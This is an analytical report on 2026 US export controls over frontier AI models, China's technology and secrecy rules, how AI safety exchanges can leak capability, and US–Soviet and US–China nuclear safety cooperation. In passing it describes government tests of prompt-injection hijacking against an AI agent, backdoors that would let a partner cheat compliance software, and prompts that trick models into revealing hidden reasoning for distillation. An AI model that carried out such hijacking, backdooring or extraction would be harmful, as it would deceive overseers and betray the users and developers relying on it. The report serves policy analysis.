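The government gave two legal grounds, according to a Mondaq article by the law firm Mayer Brown. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The section fits fairly well, since a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws is both new and important to security, and the section mentions informing a single person as one way to impose a control. However, the statute also requires a process for identifying such technologies, including a public comment period, and a court would probably have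 asked whether Mythos had been through that process.

The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for using this power against every foreign person in the world.

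The wide reach of Lutnick's letter has some justification. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from London under a false name, so a licence rule for China alone would be easy to evade. But that argument would justify a worldwide control on nearly any online service, and the section refers to "specific exports". The letter applied to a Canadian programmer fixing a legal database as well as to a spy.

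A lawsuit with similar facts followed. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that it had exceeded its powers under the statute. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential".

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of trusted partners, to those partners' foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, so for a few days the model with stronger safeguards was more tightly restricted. On 30 June the government withdrew the directive.

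Legion then dropped its case, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No judge had ruled on whether the letter was lawful, so the government can send another one on the same theory, and the next company to receive one will know no more about its chances in court than Anthropic did.

### Is an answer from a model an export?

Lutnick's theory depended on treating access to a model as a release, even though the weights never left Anthropic's computers. For years BIS had told companies the opposite about cloud software, which runs on the provider's machines. Bloomberg published the June letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reduces the dispute to one unsettled question, whether a provider exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply.

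In its earliest opinion on the subject, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that one company's rental of computing capacity over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the company sent its customers no goods, software or technology. The company also didn't have to ask about its customers' nationality. Unpublished manuals or advice on how to use the service could still count as technology.

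In a January 2011 opinion, BIS found that a cloud provider makes no deemed export when a foreign employee administers systems that hold customers' controlled data. DeButts (2014) describes the next opinion, from November 2014, as completing BIS's guidance for companies that sell software as an online service.

That opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), concerned customers who used an application on an American server without downloading it. BIS found that this was not an export of software, even when the users worked for a foreign government. A developer who read all three opinions would have concluded that no licence was needed for a Chinese customer to send prompts to a model in Virginia, or for a foreign engineer to keep the server running.

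BIS can partly defend the change. Its 2009 opinion assumed that customers ran their own programs on their own data and that the provider couldn't see what they were doing. Anthropic supplies the program, and most of the knowledge in an answer comes from the model. BIS also wrote in 2014 that there "may be export of technology in this context". If a model explained to a user in Shanghai how to make a listed product, in unpublished detail, the answer could well be an export of technology.

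This supports controls on certain answers, but the June letter covered all of them, including a summary of the weather forecast. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export was the weights, the act of producing an answer or the capability. The weights stayed where they were, most answers contain nothing that needs a licence, and a capability is not obviously a good, software or information.

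The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees also depended on the government classifying the model itself as technology. Only releases of technology or source code count as deemed exports, so letting a foreign colleague in San Francisco run a finished program normally does not. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time the government had treated a model as technology. The EAR's definition of technology lists "models" among the forms that information can take, but that wording goes back to at least 1996, when it did not refer to AI.

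Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have. On the whole, the opinions and the wording of the EAR favour the view that ordinary API access is not an export, and the government's best argument covers only answers that contain controlled technology.

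Hoefer also asks which models the government should control, a question that affects anyone who shares test results. The government could control only models that add to what adversaries can already do, which was in effect Anthropic's position. Or it could control any model with a sensitive capability, on the ground that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. American officials test new models before release under agreements with the major developers, but the government has not published a standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

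### The November rule

Model weights used to have their own entry on the control list, number 4E091. The Biden administration created it in January 2025 through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, and it covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The entry never had much effect. An update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce the framework. The entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

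The chip rule that Washington announced just before the Shenzhen meeting finally removed it on 19 November 2026. The rule also added section 744.24, which covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent's department was therefore drafting a restriction on Chinese AI while he led the dialogue with China about it.

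An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to linked data centres, which share work and data as one system. An exporter therefore can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between two buildings that operate together.

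Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies use to train AI, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989.4 by 16 gives about 15,830 units per chip, so the limit of 12,000,000 units equals about 758 H100s.

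Running 758 of these chips for 90 days at 40% of their top speed would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a fortieth of the training computation at which the old control on weights began, so the new limit affects Chinese companies with projects well below the largest in size. Safety testing needs much less computing power. A server with eight H100s can run many large models and uses about 1% of the allowance, so a Chinese laboratory could rent enough American hardware for a joint evaluation and stay far below the limit.

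The November rule addresses remote use without calling it an export. The licence applies to the physical chips and depends on what the exporter knows about their future use. The rule is legally much safer than the June letter because a chip is clearly an item. It also suggests that officials who want to control remote access don't need Lutnick's theory, at least for computing power. But the rule doesn't help them with a finished model running on a developer's own American servers, because those chips may never have crossed a border.

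Some of the rule is still open. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects arguments about the threshold and about how to count linked sites. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

### What Chinese participants may share

China controls technology exports through a catalogue that bans some and requires a licence for others. In August 2020 its commerce and science ministries added algorithms that recommend content to individual users, along with some speech technology. The Trump administration was then pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The new entry gave Beijing a say over any sale that included the recommendation algorithm.

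China's procedure for exporting restricted technology makes joint work awkward to plan. A Chinese company must obtain a letter of intent from the authorities before it begins substantive negotiations with a foreign party, and then a licence once it has a contract. The rules cover technical cooperation as well as sales, so they could apply to a safety project even if nobody paid for anything. China's Export Control Law of 2020 also applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation gives controlled technology to a foreigner, much like the American rule on deemed exports.

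The catalogue's entries on recommendations and speech don't fit a general-purpose model well, because it can do both and much else. Controls on AI models that Beijing was drafting in 2026 could settle where such models fit. Beijing has let Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models for anyone to download, so it evidently doesn't regard every release as a loss.

Secrecy law is probably the bigger obstacle to frank talk. China's State Secrets Law, revised in February 2024, covers defence, military activities, and science and technology, among other fields, and lets secrecy authorities decide doubtful cases. The revision also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would do harm if they leaked.

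An American engineer can at least look up a product on a list, but a Chinese engineer often has to guess whether an official would consider a disclosure harmful. A report on why a PLA drone crashed is almost certainly secret, while a private laboratory's scores on a public test almost certainly are not. The difficult cases are in between, such as unpublished tests of a commercial model that the laboratory also supplies to the army. A careful Chinese participant will say nothing about those, and the Americans may mistake the silence for a negotiating tactic.

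### Six acts under today's rules

Suppose an American developer wants to share unclassified work on a general-purpose civilian model with a private Chinese laboratory that is not on the Entity List and has no known link to military intelligence.

| Act | Is a US licence needed? | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Handing over a published paper | No. Published information is outside the EAR. | Nothing about the paper, but unpublished details that come up in discussion need separate analysis. |
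| Showing a slide of test scores | Almost never. A score is rarely information necessary to build or run anything. | Notes on why the model failed and how to fix it may count as technology. |
| Sending unpublished test code | Usually not. The code is subject to the EAR but probably EAR99. | Tests that contain hacking tools or weapons knowledge may match a listed entry. |
| Giving a live demonstration | No, if viewers see only ordinary answers. | A demonstration where the visitors choose the prompts is hard to tell apart from API access. |
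| Giving API access | Probably not, under the opinions of 2009 and 2014. | The June letter took the opposite view, and no court has ruled on it. |
| Sending the weights | Possibly not, since the weights entry is gone and they may be EAR99. | Another entry may cover a model with strong hacking skills, and BIS could send an is-informed letter at any time. |

The last row means that there may be no standing rule against transferring a model's weights, the most complete transfer of all. A developer would be unwise to rely on that, because in June the government shut down access to two models over much less than the loss of their weights.

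Who receives the information can matter more than how it is shared. If the laboratory were Zhipu, the developer would need a licence to share the test code and the weights, but could still hand over the paper. If a Chinese citizen on the developer's own staff in California read the test code, that would be a deemed export to China, though an EAR99 classification would normally make a licence unnecessary.

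## What counts as capability leakage?

Capability leakage occurs when an exchange lets a rival do something sooner than it otherwise could have. Export rules depend on what is shared and who receives it, so they can permit an exchange that helps a rival a great deal or prohibit one that gives it nothing new.

Suppose an American engineer mentions over dinner that her laboratory spent four months on one way of training a model to find software flaws and then gave up. Her remark probably does not count as "technology" under the EAR, because nobody needs to know about a failed method to build anything. But it could save a team at a Chinese laboratory the same four months.

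Suppose an engineer emails Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) an unpublished script that counts how often a model refuses requests. She needs a licence because the company is on the Entity List. Sending the script without one would be an offence, but it would give Z.ai no new capability, because its engineers could write such a script in an afternoon. A lawyer can tell engineers what they may share, but judging what a rival would gain from it requires someone who knows the rival's research.

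### Four risks of working together

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in cooperating with a rival on technical AI safety.

- **Advancing the frontier for everyone.** Joint safety research may make AI more capable everywhere. Neither side gains on the other, but both reach dangerous abilities sooner. A government might decline to do such research even by itself.
- **Helping the rival more.** The side that is behind may gain more from the results, or from the people, knowledge and computers it can use during the project. This is the usual worry of whoever is ahead.
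- **Exposing other secrets.** To estimate how much damage AI hackers could do to a country's networks, researchers need to know where those networks are weak.
- **Opening a way to do harm.** A partner could misuse shared computers or hide a backdoor in software that the two sides write together. If the software checks compliance with an agreement, the backdoor could let the partner cheat and still pass.

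A backdoor isn't leakage, since the partner that plants it learns nothing from it. Backdoors need a different defence, such as publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws. The other three risks involve someone gaining capability or knowledge, but only "helping the rival more" reduces the leader's advantage in AI.

### How safety knowledge becomes capability

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank RAND, describes several ways safety work can make AI more capable. It cites almost no cases, and the evidence is much better for some of these ways than for others.

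The best-documented route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer uses their ratings to train the model towards answers that people prefer. Researchers developed the method largely to make AI do what people want, which also makes it more useful. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method also works for any set of values, and RAND notes that it can teach a model Chinese Communist Party ideology as easily as freedom and equality.

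Chinese developers use the method too. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model describes a stage of training on human preferences. But the method had been available in published research for years, so its spread is weak evidence of what a private conversation would leak.

Tests can also reveal how to get better results from a model. To find the worst a model could do, testers have to bring out its best performance, and the methods that work for them will also work for ordinary users. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and later became part of the standing instructions for some reasoning models.

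*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), provides a small recent case. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a three-line prompt written by Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The prompt only asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, so some of the gain may have come from answers that were easier to mark. Even so, the prompt made a measurable difference, and in this case the know-how went from China to the United States.

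A developer can use a hacking test to train a model to hack. ExploitBench, one of the tests CAISI used, gives a model a version of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine with a known flaw, along with the patch that fixes it. The model builds an attack, and the test automatically checks how far the attack gets. A developer could run this thousands of times and reinforce whatever worked. RAND warns of such reuse but doesn't identify a developer that has done it.

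There is some indirect evidence of reuse. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that models with published weights were 8 to 10 months behind the best closed models on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. This may be because developers train towards the public tests or because the answers got into their training data. If so, access to a test raises a model's score more than its ability. A rival that obtained a private test might then gain less than the owner feared, but the owner could no longer use the test to measure the rival's models accurately.

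Another route is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. According to RAND, interpretability findings have in a few cases inspired changes to the basic design of models that made them cheaper to run but no safer. Such changes would particularly help Chinese developers who are short of chips. RAND doesn't name the cases, but a model design called H3 fits the description, and the transfer again happened through published work. In 2022 Anthropic researchers published a study of "induction heads", small mechanisms that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Later that year, a Stanford-led team used a task based on induction heads to see where a cheaper design fell short of the standard one, and built H3 to fix the weakness. A language model that combined H3 with standard parts generated text 2.4 times as fast as a standard model.

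Imbrie and Kania describe the route that matters most to armed forces, in which reliability lets a military field a weapon sooner. This route also has the least evidence behind it. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster, and warns that a military might rely on AI that is safer but still unreliable enough to start a crisis. American officials had a similar fear about giving Pakistan permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. RAND has no example of help with AI safety bringing a weapon into service sooner. Such a case would be hard to spot because the PLA doesn't explain the timing of its deployments.

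CAISI's results suggest that such help might matter for defending against hijacking. CAISI tested whether hidden instructions in an email, calendar entry or document could hijack GLM-5.2 while it was working as an agent. None of the public attacks succeeded, but the attacks that CAISI's automated system developed for each model succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against the closed American models. An army would want good protection against hijacking before it let a model read its messages. If an American developer explained its defences to Z.ai, that could make Chinese banks safer, but it could also make Chinese command posts more capable.

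### Counting leakage in months

A practical way to measure leakage is to estimate how many months an exchange saves the rival. Only information that is not public counts, and only until the rival would have found it alone. As a rough formula:

months saved = months until the rival would have had it anyway × share by which it speeds up the rival's work in the meantime

Sharing something already public leaks nothing, because the rival would not have had to wait for it. The speed-up also matters, because learning a trick two months early rarely brings a whole project forward by two months. If the trick makes the work go 10% faster during those two months, the rival ends up about six days (0.2 months) ahead of where it would have been.

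In a hypothetical case, an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese one in AI hacking. It could share a ten-page summary of its test methods, nine pages of which repeat published work. Or it could share both the summary and the full test set, which consists of hundreds of tasks, the answers and the automatic scoring. The numbers below are invented.

| | Summary of test methods | Summary and full test set |
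|---|---|---|
| Time until the rival would have it anyway | 2 months | 5 months |
| Speed-up in the meantime | 10% | 40% |
| Months saved | 0.2 | 2 |
| Lead remaining, out of 6 months | 5.8 months | 4 months |
| Risk of a serious accident in the next year, down from 4% | 3% | 2.5% |

Sharing the summary lowers accident risk by one percentage point and shortens the government's lead by 0.2 months. Sharing the test set as well lowers the risk by only another half a point and shortens the lead by a further 1.8 months, or 3.6 months per point. It is therefore sensible for a government to share the summary and withhold the test set, unless it cares very little about its lead.

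The answer changes if the rival has nearly finished a similar test set. If the rival needs only one more month, sharing the full set saves it 0.4 months instead of 2. The developer then gives up only 0.2 months of lead for the extra half point of safety, and sharing everything looks much better. The developer's knowledge of its rival's progress can therefore matter more than the contents of the test.

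Nobody will know these numbers precisely, and people who favour an exchange can always pick a low speed-up. It is better to use a range and check whether the decision changes within it. Someone also has to make a political judgement about how much safety a month of lead is worth.

Counting the months of lead lost also misses some harms. A list of weak points in a power grid doesn't speed up anyone's AI research, but it could enable enormous damage in a war. If joint research speeds up both sides equally, the lead stays the same, but everyone gets dangerous abilities sooner. These harms need separate checks before anyone counts the months.

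OpenAI faced this kind of choice when it published figures for how well its models predict text they have not seen. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, on the blog thezvi, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that competitors would see more clearly where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

The figures show little progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in pretraining, the stage where a model learns from huge amounts of text, and then large gains from GPT-5.3 onwards. They don't explain how to build anything, but a competitor could use them to decide where to direct its computing power. The benefit is likely small, since others in the field could probably guess much of this from the models themselves.

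### How far ahead is the United States?

The six-month lead in the example is realistic. Estimates published in 2026 mostly range from three to eight months, and much of the difference comes from how people measure the lead.

CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. It treats models like students taking an exam and estimates each model's ability together with each question's difficulty:

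chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then looks for the date when an American model first showed the same ability. It also scores ability on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's model appeared only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. CAISI had committed to its own tests in advance, and some of them were not public. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. On a public test of graduate-level science, they scored 96% and 90%. The public test is a poor measure of the gap because both models scored close to the maximum.

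In July CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025. In hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On PortBench it did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had claimed that its coding ability fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) gives the shortest of the recent estimates, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the leading Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. This method adds a day to the gap every day until a better open model comes out, so the estimate depends partly on the date it is made.

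| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | About 3 months |

Other measurements fall within the same range. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, found a gap of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Both compare open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, though the best open models are mostly Chinese.

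All these figures leave out unreleased models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic, for example, kept its first Mythos model from the public. The lead inside the laboratories may therefore be longer than any public estimate.

CAISI's figures are probably the best guide to ability, because they rely partly on tests that developers could not prepare for. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, but it publishes its method and most of its tests are public. In talks on a particular subject, the gap there matters more than the overall gap. A four-month lead in hacking would leave much less room for a mistake than an eight-month lead overall.

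### Leakage that needs no talks

A rival can gain capability without attending any meetings. The main example is distillation, in which a developer trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. The developer may also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of industrial-scale distillation. The agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, Moonshot allegedly took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models, and Z.ai billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The agencies described fake accounts, resellers that hide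 where a request comes from, and prompts that trick a model into writing out its hidden reasoning.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said they reflected American "anxiety and double standards", according to the Associated Press (2026). It also said that AI companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The agencies had said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", not that Beijing had ordered them.

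Some distillation almost certainly took place. Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024, according to Just Security, and Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models. These companies compete with Chinese developers and so have a motive to accuse them, but China's Commerce Ministry defended the practice in its reply as much as it denied the charge. It is harder to tell how much of China's progress distillation explains.

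One allegation shows how hard it is to decide what counts as capability leakage. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But Fable 5 had been out for only days when Anthropic withdrew it on 12 June. According to the National Law Review, access returned on 1 July and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, but it must have built most of the model before then.

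Bessent says that because Chinese companies distil American models, they "can never get ahead of us". A model that only imitates another will struggle to overtake it. But developers can combine distillation with their own research, and in July Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was more cautious in April. He expected companies that depend on distillation to have trouble as American developers got better at blocking it, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

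Distillation also shows that the legal test for leakage is a poor guide to how much capability an act transfers. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. It breaks the American companies' terms of use, but it may transfer much more capability than many acts that plainly require an export licence.

Chips let a developer use what it knows about training models, though they contain none of that knowledge themselves. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Z.ai has delayed releases since it became harder to rent chips in other Asian countries. The article suggests that limits on both chips and distillation could widen the gap, now three to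 six months, to about nine months. If that rough estimate is right, chips and distillation together are worth three to six months to Chinese developers, far more than the 0.2 months in the invented example of a summary.

Capabilities can also leak through people. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Most hiring is legal, though, and an experienced engineer can answer a new employer's questions for years. Hiring across borders can also benefit both countries. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and Bucknall and colleagues note that its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, went on to found the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 researchers at the laboratory introduced residual networks, a method for training much deeper neural networks, and researchers around the world adopted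 it.

Nobody has publicly traced a Chinese advance in AI to a safety talk. This is only mildly reassuring, because the talks so far have been few and shallow. Detailed technical talks could also reveal information that distillation can't easily capture, such as which training methods failed or how a developer detects attempts to copy its model. Developers should be much more careful with that kind of information than with anything a customer could learn by using the model.

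### Would rivals discover it all anyway?

RAND argues that even a few months' lead over China could be important, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. It accepts that there is some truth in a common argument for sharing more, which is that China has excellent researchers who will work out the same things sooner or later. A month's lead is worth more when models improve faster, and there are signs that progress has sped up. The blog thezvi, for instance, cites OpenAI's pretraining figures as further evidence of acceleration.

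The argument that the rival would find the information anyway is still a good one for information it is about to find, and with a gap of four to eight months, there is a lot of that. But the argument ignores how soon the rival would find it. Sharing a trick that a Chinese team would find next week gives away almost no advantage, while sharing one it would not find for a year could give away a lot.

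The argument that a recipient would soon discover a method anyway also weakens the case for sharing safety methods. If a Chinese developer would discover one on its own in two months, sharing it now prevents only the accidents it would stop during those two months. People who use this argument to play down the risk of an exchange should also lower their estimate of its benefit.

Talks are more likely to help when the rival already knows a safety method but isn't using it. CAISI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, and the model never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. Methods for training a model to refuse are widely published, so Z.ai probably knows them already. American testers could press the company on these results without teaching it anything new. The gain would be limited,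 however, because anyone who downloads the model's weights can remove its safeguards.

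## What safety knowledge did nuclear rivals share, and what did it give away?

The United States has shared nuclear safety knowledge with both the Soviet Union and China, which provides some historical evidence for testing ideas about capability leakage. Most of what it shared seems to have given away very little. The best-documented leak came from engineers helping to investigate a rocket failure.

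### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It keeps a switch in the arming circuit open until someone enters the right code, so a thief or rogue officer cannot set off the weapon without the code. Later versions shut down after several wrong guesses. The high command keeps the code and releases it only with an order to fire. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, mainly to weapons it kept in Europe.

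American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would kill as many Americans as an authorised one. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the idea in a speech at a conference in Michigan. Bucknall and colleagues say that the United States also shared basic designs with the Soviet Union, and that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

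There is little public evidence of what Soviet engineers did with the lock designs. Even if they used everything, it saved them time on building locks, not bombs. The most important secrets were the codes, and the Soviet Union could build its own locks without them.

China asked for the same help and didn't get it. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, where his hosts asked for PAL technology. He took the request to Washington, but Energy Department officials said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted, according to Hecker (2026) in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. The legal argument looks weak, since the treaty forbids helping non-nuclear countries make nuclear weapons, and China had tested its first bomb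 in 1964.

In 1994, Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, and his colleagues suggested that Russia might already have helped China with the locks. If so, the refusal only delayed China in getting them, and in the meantime the United States faced Chinese weapons that were easier to misuse.

RAND attributes the different outcomes partly to earlier contact between experts, which the United States had with the Soviet Union but not with China or Pakistan. That doesn't explain the Chinese case very well, because Agnew had enough contacts to become the first Westerner at Lop Nur but couldn't persuade his own government.

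American officials worried that helping Pakistan secure its warheads could lead it to keep more of them ready for use. A government that fears theft or mutiny may store its warheads away from its missiles. Good locks make it less risky to hand complete weapons to units in the field. If a lock makes each ready weapon ten times less likely to go off without orders, but the government responds by keeping 20 weapons ready instead of one, the total risk doubles.

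*The New York Times* reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials feared an American lock for a nuclear weapon might contain a hidden switch for disabling it. This backdoor problem gets worse the closer the shared technology is to the weapon.

### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither ratified it for years, and American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site. Scientists from both countries attended both tests, the first in Nevada on 17 August and the second near Semipalatinsk in September, according to the White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988).

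The American method, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a hole close to the bomb. As the underground shock wave spread, it crushed the cable from the end nearest the explosion. A recorder on the surface kept sending pulses down the cable and timing their echoes from the crushed end:

distance to the crushed end = speed of the pulse × echo time ÷ 2

Repeating this thousands of times a second showed how fast the shock wave was moving, and so how powerful the explosion was. An explosion with eight times the energy produces a shock of the same strength at twice the distance. For a 150-kiloton explosion, that distance is only about 14% greater than for a 100-kiloton one, so the teams needed to know exactly where the cable was and what kind of rock surrounded it.

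Measuring the power of a nuclear test with CORRTEX meant bringing a lot of foreign equipment very close to the bomb. A photo caption in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* describes American airmen loading 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of CORRTEX equipment for the Soviet site. Seismometers could estimate the power of a test from far away, but less precisely.

A cable so close to a bomb can also pick up electrical signals from the explosion, and a weapons designer could learn how the bomb works from their timing. Both sides therefore wanted the instruments to record the shock wave but not those signals. The American files listed by the National Archives include an evaluation of an "Anti-Intrusion Device", which would presumably block unwanted signals, and a memo on "Intrusiveness Issues". The Americans also gave the Soviets papers on the accuracy of their timing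 signals, since the hosts had to trust equipment they hadn't built.

van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, credit the negotiations of 1982 to 1990 with new ways to check compliance and a change in attitudes about whether the Soviet Union was complying. The 1974 treaty finally came into force in December 1990. Each side learned how powerful the other's explosion was and something about how the other ran its tests, but there is no public evidence that either built a better weapon as a result.

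The experiment also put Americans in contact with Soviet participants, who included specialists from the two main Soviet weapons institutes, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. American laboratories began working directly with those institutes in 1992. The earlier contact probably helped, as RAND would expect, but the collapse of the Soviet Union gave both sides a much stronger reason to cooperate.

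### Cameras with a limit

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. It restricted the cameras and other sensors on board to limit what members could learn. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, the host could inspect the plane before a flight to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, with resolutions set in advance. The host could also insist on providing its own plane.

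The resolution limit for ordinary cameras was 30 centimetres, sharp enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to study the tank's fittings. A camera that can pick out 30-centimetre details from 3,000 metres can pick out details of about 10 centimetres from 1,000 metres, so certification set a minimum altitude for each camera. Every member could get copies of the pictures.

However, the limit applied to each photograph, and an analyst could learn more from hundreds of them. In 2016 the head of US Strategic Command warned Congress that the flights had become an important part of Russian intelligence gathering. But companies were already selling satellite pictures of similar sharpness, so Russia could have bought much of the same information. The United States left the treaty in 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left the following year.

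### Inside the weapons laboratories

Chinese scientists began visiting Los Alamos in 1978, at first to see its civilian physics research. In 1988 the visitors included Yu Min, often called the father of China's hydrogen bomb. Two years later, five Americans toured Lop Nur and other Chinese weapons sites. The Chinese knew that only two of them were full weapons scientists. The other three were connected with intelligence analysis.

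The formal programme between US and Chinese weapons laboratories started in 1995 and was much narrower. It covered guarding and accounting for nuclear material, controlling exports and checking compliance with treaties. The Chinese hosts had also shown interest in cooperating on the safety of the weapons themselves, and Hecker recommended it, but the State Department kept the programme to less sensitive subjects. The Energy Department had already turned down a Chinese request to visit the Nevada test site.

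A group of American agencies approved every topic for the exchanges, and counterintelligence officers oversaw the work, according to *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a Stanford University critique of the congressional report that later attacked the programme. Only two people at each of three American laboratories ran the programme. Its main achievement was a joint demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of ways to protect and track nuclear material.

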